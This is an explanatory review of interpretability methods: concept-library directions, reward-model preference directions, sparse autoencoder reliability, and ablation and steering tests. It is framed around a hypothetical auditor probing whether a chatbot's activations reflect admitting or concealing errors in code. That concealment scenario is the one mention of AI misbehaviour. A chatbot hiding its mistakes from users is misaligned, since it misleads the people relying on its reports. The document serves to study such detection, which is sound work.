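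When Scherbakov and colleagues split the full set of 1,000 stories per pole into halves, the directions from the two halves had a median cosine of 0.994 to 0.995, whereas the formula predicts only 0.98. The directions agreed more closely than predicted because the split kept each story with its counterpart, so whatever the two stories shared cancelled out. On these figures, the pairing removed about three quarters of the noise. The auditor could get some of the same benefit by collecting both an admission and a concealment for each programming exercise.

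Adding stories reduces only sampling noise, so it would not remove apology from the direction. Some directions also take longer to stabilise than the medians suggest. The pair for truthfulness and lying was among the slowest 5 per cent in every model, probably because the wording for its two poles is similar.

### Why the opposite is part of the name

Scherbakov and colleagues adapted their method from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), by Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic. By their account, the Anthropic researchers used synthetic stories to find a direction for each emotion $e$, subtracting the average over the other emotions:

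$$v_e=\mu_e-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne e}\mu_j$$

Here $\mu_e$ is the average activation on stories about emotion $e$, and $n$ is the number of emotions. The direction for an emotion depends on which other emotions are on the list. Suppose one coordinate of $\mu_e$ is $+1$ for pleasant emotions, including calm, and $-1$ for unpleasant ones. If eight of the ten other emotions are unpleasant, their average is $-0.6$ and the "calm" direction is 1.6 on that coordinate. If eight of the ten are pleasant, it is only 0.4, even though the name and the stories about calm are the same.

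If a language model writes the stories for each emotion separately, the stories may differ in topic, style or plot as well as emotion, and the direction computed from them can reflect those differences too. Removing directions that vary in neutral text helps, but Scherbakov and colleagues argue that it doesn't fully solve the problem.

They therefore treat a concept and its chosen opposite as one unit. A fixed opposite keeps the direction from changing when someone adds other concepts to the library, and the shared setup limits accidental differences between the stories. But the direction represents only that contrast. For her replies, the auditor should look first at "admitting error vs hiding error". A match with "truthfulness vs lying" would be evidence about a different contrast, even if she calls both "honesty".

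Scherbakov and colleagues also repeated an experiment from the Anthropic work. A user writes that they feel great after taking the painkiller Tylenol, and the researchers vary only the dose. Some directions rose with the dose just before the model replied. They also rose with doses of ibuprofen and cough syrup, but not with the number of steps in a similar message about walking. However, for each model, the researchers plotted the two directions out of 1,036 that showed this pattern most strongly. A fair comparison would search 1,036 random directions for the same pattern, but the plots show only one random direction.

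### A test with eleven names

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, made much the same comparison as the auditor, but with a direction learned from human preferences. They studied reward models, which score a chatbot's replies so that developers can train it to give replies people prefer. They started with Skywork, an open reward model that scores a reply by multiplying the activation at its last token by a fixed weight vector.

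They kept Skywork's activations but learned new weights from people who had chosen between pairs of replies. If $\Delta$ is the activation for the preferred reply minus the activation for the rejected one, the model gives the choice of user $u$ a probability of

$$\sigma\big(\Delta^\top V(\bar w+\delta_u)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and the columns of $V$ are a few directions that all users share. The weights $\bar w$ are common to everyone, and $\delta_u$ adjusts them for one user. The vector $V\bar w$ is therefore a single direction for the preferences of the whole population.

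The personal adjustments did not improve accuracy on real data. Setting them all to zero changed accuracy on new choices by $-0.0007\pm0.0019$. The method did find personal preferences that the researchers planted in simulated users, where a user's own direction was 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's. The population direction predicted people's choices about 3 points better than Skywork's own weights.

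Eldagla and colleagues fitted this direction to the choices of 941 people and, to interpret it, compared it with 11 named concepts. For each concept, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about 50 pairs of replies that were meant to differ only in that concept. The named direction was the average difference in activation between the two replies in a pair. The last column of the table covers a second version of six concepts.

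| Concept | Cosine with the learned direction | Cosine with Skywork's own weights | Cosine between two versions of the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.077 | 0.252 | 0.758 |
| Helpfulness | 0.065 | 0.494 | — |
| Fluency | 0.062 | −0.042 | 0.775 |
| Diversity | 0.060 | 0.408 | 0.831 |
| Formatting | 0.053 | 0.362 | 0.930 |
| Repetition | −0.041 | −0.394 | −0.248 |
| Factuality | 0.035 | 0.457 | — |
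| Sycophancy | −0.032 | −0.401 | — |
| Safety | 0.030 | 0.424 | — |
| Values | 0.030 | 0.444 | — |
| Creativity | −0.022 | −0.383 | 0.953 |

The first seven concepts beat the random-direction null at the 5 per cent level. In this 4,096-dimensional space, that level corresponds to a threshold of about 0.031, which applies to a single name chosen in advance. The best of 11 independent random names would exceed 0.044 in 5 per cent of searches, and only the first five concepts exceed that value. Since the names here overlap, the right threshold lies somewhere between 0.031 and 0.044.

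A control makes another explanation less likely, that the uneven spread of activations produced matches of this size by chance. When Eldagla and colleagues randomly reversed which reply counted as preferred and fitted the direction again, the new direction's accuracy was at chance and no concept's match exceeded the null. The matches therefore seem to depend on what people preferred, although they are tiny. Even the confidence concept accounts for only 0.6 per cent of the learned direction's squared length.

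The learned direction has a cosine of about 0.03 with Skywork's own weights, which match most of the names far better. When Eldagla and colleagues removed the component along Skywork's weights, the seven significant cosines kept between 64 and 102 per cent of their size, and five remained significant. These results don't support the claim in their discussion that the learned direction gets most of its matches from this small overlap.

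### Names that overlap

Seven matches would be seven separate findings only if the names were independent. To measure how far they overlap, Eldagla and colleagues used the effective rank of the set of named directions:

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

where $p_i$ is the $i$-th singular value's share of the total. Eleven perpendicular directions would have an effective rank of 11, and eleven copies of one direction a rank of 1. The library's effective rank was only 3.48. Safety and values had a cosine of 0.98 with each other, so their nearly identical matches with the learned direction are really one measurement with two names.

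Entries in the larger library also overlap. In Qwen3-8B, the direction for warmth against coldness has a cosine of 0.943 with the one for empathy against indifference. Six directions account for 64 per cent of the squared length of all 1,036 entries. The most important of the six runs roughly from good to bad, with entries such as earning or breaking trust near its ends. Scherbakov and colleagues also grouped the entries by similarity and found a cluster of 42, labelled "honesty & owning up", with an average cosine of 0.65. If the auditor's direction had a cosine of 0.3 with one of these entries and nothing else in common with the cluster, she would still expect cosines of about 0.2 with the others.

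The researchers could tell even the closest neighbours apart, because the differences between them were more than twice the estimated noise. But reliably separating "admitting error" from "honesty" in the library doesn't show which of them, if either, the auditor's probe has found.

The pattern of overlaps was almost the same in all three model families. For a typical concept, the ranking of its similarities to all the others had a correlation of 0.987 between models. The models might organise concepts in similar ways, but the pattern could also come from the stories, which were the same for every model.

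Related concepts overlap even when researchers learn each one from separate texts. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) trained a probe for each of six moral concepts, such as care, fairness and loyalty, to tell moral sentences from matched neutral ones. The six probe directions had an average cosine of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a set of non-moral concepts built in the same way. The shared part could be morality in general or the emotional weight of moral sentences, which the paper did not rule out. An auditor who searched only for "fairness" might find a match without seeing that the other five concepts would have matched too.

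A more puzzling overlap comes from Nadaf's (2026) *reward-lens*, a software toolkit for studying reward models. Nadaf built directions for six concepts and compared them with the weights of two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. ArmoRM scores replies on 19 objectives, so Nadaf used the average of its 19 weight vectors.

| Concept | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 0.074 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | −0.052 |
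| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.080 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.047 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.062 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.080 |

Confidence and hedging are close to opposites, yet both match positively in both models. Perhaps the reward models favour something that the examples of both concepts share, such as being fuller replies than the texts Nadaf contrasted them with. Someone who had tested only one of the two concepts could have concluded that Skywork rewards caution, or the reverse, depending on which one they chose.

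Nadaf's "agreement" has a cosine of $+0.340$ with Skywork's weights, while Eldagla and colleagues' "sycophancy" has one of $-0.401$ with the same model's weights. Nadaf suggests that Skywork rewards agreement on substance but penalises flattery, citing a separate test on only two pairs of replies, in which Skywork scored the flattering replies lower. The difference could also come from the texts that each study used as the opposite of its concept. In either case, the label "agreement" is too vague to interpret without seeing the texts on both sides of the contrast.

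Nadaf also reports a causal test, which adds each direction to an activation and measures the change in reward. In Skywork, the reward rose by between 2.8 and 3.0 times the cosine for all six concepts. This is what one would expect if the addition takes place at the last layer, as it does by default in the toolkit. Almost nothing then remains to be computed except the product with the weight vector $w_r$, so adding $\alpha v$, with $v$ of length one, changes the reward by about

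$$\alpha\,w_r^\top v=\alpha\,\|w_r\|\cos(w_r,v)$$

The test therefore repeats the cosine measurement on a different scale and adds little evidence.

### When another model writes the texts

Eldagla and colleagues also tested how much a named direction depends on who writes its texts. They gave two language models identical prompts for six concepts and computed a direction for each concept from each model's texts. The two directions for a concept had an average cosine of 0.667, and those for "repetition" had a cosine of $-0.248$. Directions from two halves of one model's texts had cosines between 0.85 and 0.99, so a shortage of examples cannot explain the disagreement between models.

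For repetition, both sets of texts looked correct when the researchers inspected them. One way to get opposed directions from correct texts is through a second difference that the prompt does not control. Suppose one model's repetitive replies are longer than its other replies, while the other model's are shorter. If the shift in length is 1.29 times the shift in repetition, the two directions are $(1,\,1.29)$ and $(1,\,-1.29)$, with a cosine of

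$$\frac{1-1.29^2}{1+1.29^2}\approx-0.25$$

Eldagla and colleagues point out that their matches with the learned direction, at 0.03 to 0.08, are far smaller than 0.667, and conclude that matches of this size depend on which model wrote the texts. That may be true, but the comparison does not establish it. If a different model wrote the texts, a match of 0.05 could remain or disappear, depending on how the part that changes relates to the learned direction.

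To see this, write the new version of a named direction as $u'=c\,u+\sqrt{1-c^2}\,e$, where $u$ is the old version, $c$ is their cosine and $e$ is a perpendicular direction that contains everything that changed. All the vectors have length one. The match with the learned direction $\hat w$ becomes

$$\hat w^\top u'=c\,\hat w^\top u+\sqrt{1-c^2}\;\hat w^\top e$$

Suppose first that $e$ is random with respect to $\hat w$. With $c=0.667$, a match of 0.05 becomes 0.033 on average, with a standard deviation of $0.745/64\approx0.012$. The match would almost certainly keep its sign but would fall below the 5 per cent significance threshold of 0.031 about 40 per cent of the time. A list of the names with significant matches would therefore be less reliable than the signs of the matches.

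The change could instead be systematic. If the learned direction responds only to a core that both versions contain equally, the match stays at 0.05. But if $\hat w$ has a cosine of $-0.1$ with $e$, the match becomes $-0.041$. A cosine of $-0.045$ would bring it to zero. That is about the size of the matches with fluency and formatting, so a difference in style between the two writers could plausibly have this effect.

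The change may have been systematic. When Eldagla and colleagues measured the learned direction against the second versions, the order of the names stayed the same, but diversity fell below the significance level. If diversity's change had been random, its match should have been about $0.049\pm0.009$, with only a few per cent chance of falling below that level. However, the chance that at least one of confidence, fluency, diversity and formatting would do so was around one in ten, so the evidence is weak.

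The result for repetition is also less clear than it seems. Eldagla and colleagues say that repetition's negative cosine makes the sign of its match unstable. If the change were random, the original match of $-0.041$ would become about $+0.010\pm0.015$, which is too close to zero to count as a match with the opposite sign, so the name would stop matching.

### Why good classification can hide different directions

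Scherbakov and colleagues found that directions transfer almost perfectly between story-writing models, while Eldagla and colleagues found that they can change a great deal. Much of this apparent disagreement comes from what the studies measured. The near-perfect figures are AUROCs. The cosines between story-writing models were similar in the two libraries, at about 0.87 in the larger one and an average of 0.85 in the smaller one for the five concepts other than repetition.

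A direction can change quite a lot before classification suffers. If the scores within each pole follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, and the poles' averages differ by $m$, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a direction has an AUROC of 0.999 on stories by the same writer. A direction from another writer, with a cosine of 0.87 to the first, reduces the gap $m$ to 87 per cent of its size. If the spread stays the same, the AUROC falls only to 0.996. Even at a cosine of 0.667 it would be 0.98. When the cosine is negative, as for repetition, the gap reverses, so a direction from one writer's texts would give the other writer's repetitive replies lower average scores than the replies they were contrasted with.

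The two libraries also differ in ways that could affect how much a change of writer matters. Scherbakov and colleagues used a description of both poles, 1,000 stories per pole and a shared setup for each pair of stories, which should cancel many of a writer's habits. They also ran the stories through ordinary language models and averaged over many tokens, while Eldagla and colleagues used one token per reply in a reward model. Several of the smaller library's concepts, such as repetition and formatting, are matters of style, where writers are likely to differ. Neither study varied these factors separately, so it is unclear which matter most.

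Learned directions can also differ while giving similar scores. Eldagla and colleagues split their 941 people into two groups and learned a population direction from each. The two directions had a cosine of only 0.372, but their scores on new pairs had a correlation of 0.924. One group's direction predicted the other group's choices almost as well as that group's own direction did (66.97 against 67.17 per cent).

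This is possible because a cosine counts every coordinate equally, while scores depend mainly on coordinates along which activations vary. Take the directions $(1,\,1.3,\,0)$ and $(1,\,0,\,1.3)$. Their cosine is $1/(1+1.3^2)\approx0.37$. If the three coordinates are uncorrelated and the last two have only a twentieth of the first one's variance, the correlation between the scores is

$$\frac{1}{1+1.3^2/20}\approx0.92$$

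The auditor should therefore compare scores as well as directions. She could run a large set of real replies through the model, score each one with her probe and with the library's direction, and calculate the correlation between the scores. If the correlation is high but the cosine is low, the two directions rank replies similarly despite pointing different ways. Confounds such as tone can also produce this result, so the replies should include curt admissions and apologetic concealments.

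Eldagla and colleagues recommend that researchers either report which model wrote the texts or average each named direction over several writers. If every pair of writers gives directions with a cosine of 0.87, the average of two would have a cosine of about 0.90 with another writer's direction, and the average of very many would reach about 0.93. If the cosine between pairs is 0.667, these figures fall to 0.73 and 0.82. But averaging removes only what differs between writers, so the auditor might still need stories in which characters admit errors without apologising.

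## Do dictionaries learned from the model recover its own features?

People choose the names in a concept library and write the texts that each direction depends on. An SAE seems to avoid both problems, because it learns its dictionary from the model's activations on ordinary text, and its features are labelled afterwards. If the auditor's direction matched an SAE feature labelled "honesty", she might have found something that the model itself uses. That would require the dictionary to contain the model's own features and the labels to describe them correctly.

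### The case for learned dictionaries

One argument for SAEs is that they take less work per concept than probes. Each new probe needs its own dataset, whereas a dictionary is trained once, and Templeton and colleagues found that they could then usually locate the feature for a concept with one or a few prompts. An SAE can also reveal features that nobody thought to look for. In one test, Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, which a transformer cannot do on request, and the model replied that it had. Just before the reply, a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. When the researchers held that feature at twice its maximum value, the model instead repeated the word and explained that it could not forget it. A feature for openness and honesty had a similar effect. An auditor who chose concepts in advance might have listed honesty, but probably not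 internal conflict.

Templeton and colleagues also compared features with difference-in-means vectors. For each of seven concepts, they computed a vector from the few positive and negative examples that would have been enough to find the feature. For gender bias and agreement, they could steer the model about as well with the vectors as with the features. For secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine, they could steer it only with the features. Templeton and colleagues also could not interpret the vectors they examined from the texts that activated those vectors most.

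The comparison favoured SAEs because it included only concepts for which steering with a feature had already worked. The vectors also came from very few texts. If they were as noisy as the story-based directions of Scherbakov and colleagues, a vector from two texts per pole would have a cosine of only about 0.4 with the vector from unlimited texts. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that vectors from more examples might work as well as features or better. Their study dates from May 2024, and researchers have since put SAEs through harder tests.

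They also thought their dictionaries were probably orders of magnitude short of containing all the model's features. In the largest one, about 65 per cent of the 34 million entries never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens. These "dead" entries have directions, but no texts that activate them and could be used to write a label, so an auditor should leave them out of her search.

### A test with known features

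Nobody has a list of a language model's true features against which to check a dictionary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore began with artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions $f_i$ in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation as

$$x=\sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\,c_i\,f_i$$

where $b_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent, and $c_i$ is its strength. On average, 20 features were present at a time. The researchers gave each SAE exactly 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active ones, so its settings matched the data.

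They tried four designs: TopK and JumpReLU, which appeared earlier; BatchTopK, which limits the number of active entries across a batch of activations rather than in each one; and Matryoshka SAEs, which arrange their entries in a hierarchy. In one version of the data, all features were equally common. In the other, which is closer to real activations, the most common feature appeared about once in 16 activations and the rarest about once in 300,000.

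| Design | Features found, equal frequencies | Features found, varied frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

When the features occurred equally often, BatchTopK had a dictionary entry with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features. Yet the three unsuccessful designs still explained about 67 per cent of the variance in that version, and all four designs explained about 71 per cent when the frequencies varied.

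An SAE can reconstruct activations without the right features because a large dictionary offers so many combinations. For any vector in 100 dimensions, the 20 closest of 3,200 random directions, fitted jointly, account for about 70 per cent of the vector's squared length, by the same calculation as for the 50-name descriptions earlier. A score of 71 per cent is therefore no evidence that a dictionary of this size has found any of the right features.

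When features varied in frequency, the SAEs mostly found the most common ones. Chatbots admitting errors in code are probably rare in the text used to train SAEs. If the dictionary has no entry for such admissions, the auditor's direction may instead match a more common, related feature, such as apology.

Korznikov and colleagues assumed that features occur independently, so they argue that a more realistic test would only be harder. Real activations should be easier in one respect, though. Projecting an activation onto a feature's direction measures that feature, but the other features present add noise. With 20 random directions in 100 dimensions, the noise has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{20/100}\approx0.45$ times the strength of a typical feature. With 160 in 2,304 dimensions, the size of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, it is about 0.26. The researchers also ran the four designs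 on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features, and TopK again did best. With 20 active entries, the average cosine between a true feature and its nearest entry was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the others.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs trained on real activations with three versions in which one part could not learn freely. In the frozen decoder version, every entry keeps its random starting direction, but the encoder still learns when the entry should be active. In the frozen encoder version, a random projection largely determines which texts activate an entry, while the entry's direction and activation threshold can learn. The soft-frozen decoder version lets each direction move, but its cosine similarity with its random start must stay at or above 0.8. If a test measures whether an SAE has learned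 the model's features, the ordinary SAE should clearly beat all three versions.

The interpretability test used two copies of a language model. One read up to 15 of the passages that most activated an entry and described the entry. The other used that description to sort 50 activating passages from 50 random ones. With the BatchTopK design, the ordinary SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen version 0.88, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30 per cent of its entries scoring above 0.7.

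Sparse probing picks the single entry whose activity best separates two classes of text, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures how accurately it classifies new ones. Causal editing tries to change one fact and leave others alone. For example, the researchers transfer some feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still has its residents speak French. The score averages success at both parts. These are the results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 entries and 160 active at a time:

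| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's main comparisons between frozen and trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, use a different frozen version for each test. No single frozen version matched the trained SAE on every test.

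The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. An entry that starts at direction $s$ can move to $0.8\,s+0.6\,f$ for any perpendicular direction $f$. If $f$ is one of the model's features, the entry has a cosine of 0.6 with it, about 29 standard deviations from chance in this space. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the entries have essentially no chance of reaching a given feature exactly, but an entry can carry a great deal of information about a feature without matching it. When they raised the minimum cosine with the starting direction to 0.95, which still allows a cosine of 0.31 with a feature, the causal editing score fell only to 0.68.

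A frozen decoder tests directions more cleanly, and the trained SAE was clearly better at causal editing. A score of 0.55 is poor, because an edit that changed nothing would leave the other facts intact and score about 0.5. Some of the frozen decoder's reconstruction also needs no learned directions. A variant with uniformly random directions explained 43 per cent of the variance, as one would expect from picking the 160 closest of 73,728 random directions and fitting them jointly.

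The frozen decoder did well on sparse probing because that test uses only the entry's activity, which the encoder had learned. An entry that points in a random direction can therefore detect a concept almost as well as a trained one. If the auditor compared her probe direction with such entries, the cosines would be at chance level, and she would notice this by checking them against the random-direction null. A large cosine with a trained SAE's entry still needs another explanation. Korznikov and colleagues show that good scores on these tests don't establish that the entries are the model's own features.

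They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than a judgment of SAEs themselves. Across two models and several designs, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. With only three training runs each, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that the two perform equally well. At the other two layers they studied, even trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on causal editing, so we can learn little from a tie there.

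The researchers go too far in suggesting that TopK's success at recovering synthetic features is an artefact of the synthetic data. They base this on the finding that frozen versions of TopK were also competitive on real activations. But if the tests on real activations cannot detect whether an SAE has recovered the model's features, similar scores for frozen and trained versions cannot show that TopK has failed to recover them.

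Korznikov and colleagues also cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark on which even simple baselines outperformed SAEs at steering. An SAE may therefore contain real features and still be a worse tool than a direction learned from labelled texts.

### Dictionaries that change with the seed

If SAEs recovered a unique set of features, retraining from different random starting weights should give the same dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs with about 33,000 entries each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same data in the same order. They paired the entries of the two dictionaries one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a pair as shared if it appeared in both pairings with a cosine similarity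 of at least 0.7 in each.

Two SAEs trained from different random seeds shared only 42 per cent of their entries. In a set of nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the entries in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. For SAEs with 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B, two seeds shared 30 per cent. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. SAEs with the activity penalty described in the first section were more consistent across seeds than TopK SAEs, the design that recovered the most synthetic features. The design that is most stable across seeds may therefore not be the one that best recovers true features.

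Some entries without a counterpart were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 on a test like the one above. Its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and a label about characters inside longer words. An auditor who used the second dictionary would have missed this feature.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and estimated how often each entry reappears in another run, again with a threshold of 0.7. The average was about 75 per cent, with most entries reappearing in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. This figure is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because the model, layer and dictionary size differ and the criterion is looser, since it ignores the encoder.

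The unstable entries were active less often. Removing four times as many of them as stable entries, to allow for this, still did far less damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 per cent of the labels for unstable entries and 11.3 per cent of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1 and 32.0 per cent respectively. GPT-5 predicted with 88 per cent accuracy whether an entry was stable, using only its label. If other models resemble GPT-2 in this respect, a broad concept such as honesty is more likely than a word fragment to have a stable entry.

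Unstable entries rarely reappeared individually, but together they spanned similar subspaces in different runs. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the SAEs often find the same subspace but divide it along different directions, much as courtesy and flattery span the same plane as honesty and deference in the earlier example. However, the auditor would learn little from matching subspaces this large. Their effective rank was about 60 per cent of the number of dimensions, so even a random direction would have more than half of its squared length inside a subspace of that size.

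In light of this work, a modest defence of SAEs is to use only the entries that recur across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled entries from several runs, removed near-duplicates, selected the most reproducible and briefly retrained the resulting dictionary. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. But all the runs share the same texts and training objective, so they can share the same errors. In the synthetic test, for instance, every run might find the common features and miss the rare ones, however many runs there were.

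The threshold of 0.7 also permits considerable change. Suppose the auditor's direction has a cosine of 0.5 with an "honesty" entry in one SAE, and that entry has a cosine of 0.7 with its counterpart in another. If the part that changed is random with respect to her direction, her direction's cosine with the counterpart would be about 0.35. She should repeat the comparison with SAEs from several seeds and check that the seeds differ. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, had started from the same seed.

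### Features that split or absorb one another

A dictionary's size affects which concepts get an entry. Paulo and Belrose describe earlier findings that a larger SAE may replace one feature with several more specific ones. Templeton and colleagues raised the same concern about their own results, noting that an SAE could group fine-grained concepts related to dishonesty in different ways.

An entry for a general feature can also be inactive where that feature applies because a more specific entry represents it instead. Researchers call this absorption. In the standard example, an SAE has one entry for words that start with L and another for "lion", and the first is inactive on "lion". This arrangement lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose the model represents "lion" as $a+b$, where $a$ means "starts with L", $b$ means "lion", and the two are perpendicular and of length one. Separate entries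 for $a$ and $b$ give a penalty of $1+1=2$. A single entry that points along $a+b$ gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$.

The same could happen to honesty in the auditor's replies. If the SAE has an entry for admitting errors in code, that entry may absorb honesty, and the general "honesty" entry would then stay inactive on the replies she is studying. A probe trained on feature values would give "honesty" no weight. Comparing directions would be more informative, because the general entry would still point towards honesty and the absorbing entry would have a cosine of about 0.71 with that direction. But the absorbing entry's label might mention only programming mistakes.

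### How accurate are the labels?

Paulo and Belrose scored labels for dictionary entries by how well a language model could use them to tell 100 texts that activate an entry from 100 that do not. The average score was 0.72, with a quarter of labels below 0.62 and only a quarter above 0.8. Testing on equal numbers of both kinds of text makes a label look more useful than it is, because most entries are rarely active. If an entry is active in 1 per cent of texts and its label sorts both kinds correctly 72 per cent of the time, only about 2.5 per cent of the texts judged to fit the label would activate the entry.

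Tests of this kind are also poor at distinguishing related concepts. Suppose an entry responds to apologies but is labeled "honesty". A grader with that label could probably separate apologetic passages from random ones about football or tax law, so the wrong label might score well. To test the label properly, the auditor could run admissions that contain no apology and apologies that conceal the truth through the SAE, and see which activate the entry.

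Labels usually describe only a feature's strongest activations. Templeton and colleagues found a Golden Gate Bridge feature that also responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks, and their other example features were also less specific when weakly active. They found it harder to measure the opposite error, in which a text fits the label but the feature stays inactive.

Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues, who trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing, and still obtained plausible labels. The invertibility theorem described earlier implies that a random network's activations still carry information about the text, so an entry can respond to a particular word or group of words. The auditor could train an SAE on a randomly initialised copy of the chatbot and look for an "honesty" entry. If she found one, it would probably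 be responding to words such as "honest" and "truth", and she should suspect that the entry in the real chatbot does too.

### Does the model have preferred axes?

The search for the model's own features assumes that some directions are special. As noted in the first section, one could rotate the coordinates of the residual stream without changing the computation. Training might still favour some coordinates over others. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues tested this in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026).

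They studied 12 models from six families. For each linguistic property, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning is, they found the single coordinate that correlated with it most strongly on one set of examples, then measured that correlation on new examples. They then rotated the coordinates at random and repeated the search. A rotation preserves every distance and angle between activations, so the results should be the same on average if the original coordinates are arbitrary.

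The original coordinates did better for every group of properties. The average advantage in correlation ranged from 0.018 for syntax to 0.054 for ratings of how strongly people perceive a word's referent through each sense. Depending on the group, the advantage appeared in 9 to 12 of the 12 models. The average correlation between a coordinate in one model and its best counterpart in another was also slightly higher, at 0.27 compared with 0.25 after a random rotation.

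The preference seems to come mostly from training. In five sizes of Pythia, the advantage in matches between two seeds rose from about 0.003 before training to 0.014 at the end. Adam, a common training algorithm, may be one cause, because it scales the update to each weight separately and so does not treat all rotations alike.

De Varda and colleagues found much higher correlations than in the original coordinates when they searched for the rotation that best aligned the coordinates with the properties. For a single yes-or-no property, such a rotation just turns one coordinate axis into a good probe direction. But one rotation fitted to all 16 linguistic tasks did about as well as separate rotations. Most of the information that a linear probe could use is therefore spread across the original coordinates.

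These results are a reason to doubt that all directions are equivalent, but they give SAEs little direct support. The test covers only perpendicular axes, one per dimension, while an SAE has many more directions, which overlap. The properties tested also did not include anything like honesty. An auditor could not use the original coordinates in place of a dictionary, because a coordinate that responds to honesty slightly more than a random direction does may also respond to many other things.

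### The model's own words as names

The Jacobian lens, described in the first section, names each direction after the word that the direction makes the model more likely to produce. Researchers don't have to write contrasting stories or guess a label from examples, and the method doesn't use a dictionary whose entries depend on a random seed.

The analyst must still choose which layer to examine, which prompts to average over, and which words count as honesty. If "honest", "truth", "admit" and "sorry" all match her direction, she cannot determine from the lens which one names the concept. The basic lens covers only single tokens, so it has no direction for a phrase such as "admitting an error". It also has only one direction for a word with several meanings, so the direction for "sound" would combine its meanings in "a loud sound" and "sound code".

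More importantly, the name refers to a word the model tends to produce, not to a property of its conduct. A chatbot about to write "to be honest, your code works fine" could have activations with a large component along "honest" while it conceals an error. A chatbot that plainly reports the error may not tend to use the word at all. The auditor would need to check how both kinds of reply score on the "honest" direction before treating a match as evidence about honesty.

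Comparing a probe with the lens is fairer in one way than comparing it with a concept library. The lens scores an activation by multiplying it by the direction for a word, and a linear probe does the same with its own direction, so the auditor could compare her logistic probe with the lens directly instead of with difference-in-means vectors. She would still have to allow for the size of the search. If the vocabulary had 128,000 tokens, the best match among that many random directions in 4,096 dimensions would have an average cosine similarity of about 0.07. Real word directions overlap and vary unevenly, so they could require a higher threshold.

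## Does the model use the direction that carries the name?

Even if the auditor's direction matched "admitting error" in the library and an "honesty" feature in several SAEs, it might not affect the chatbot's replies. To find out, she has to change the activations and see whether the replies change.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Ablation tests whether a behaviour needs the direction. The auditor takes conversations in which the chatbot admits its error, removes the direction from the activations and counts how many admissions remain. Steering tests whether changing the direction is enough to change the behaviour. She takes conversations in which the chatbot hides its error, adds the direction and counts how many concealments turn into admissions. The two tests can disagree:

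| Role of the direction | Effect of removing it | Effect of adding it |
|---|---|---|
| The only route to an admission | Admissions stop | Admissions appear |
| One of several routes | Little change | Admissions appear |
| Works only together with another signal, such as having noticed the error | Admissions stop | Little change where the other signal is missing |
| A by-product of whatever causes admissions | Little change | Little change |

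Ablation alone would not tell her whether the model uses a direction as one of several routes or only produces it as a by-product. If she only steered, as Scherbakov and colleagues did with their story-based directions, she could dismiss a direction that admissions depend on.

The ablation test goes back to amnesic probing, which Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2021. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, such as part of speech, on BERT's activations and removed the probe's direction. They repeated this on what was left until no linear probe did better than guessing, then measured how much worse BERT had become at predicting words. Deleting many directions does some damage whatever they contain, so they compared the result with deleting the same number of random directions. How well a probe could decode a property was a poor predictor of how much removing that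 property hurt BERT's word prediction.

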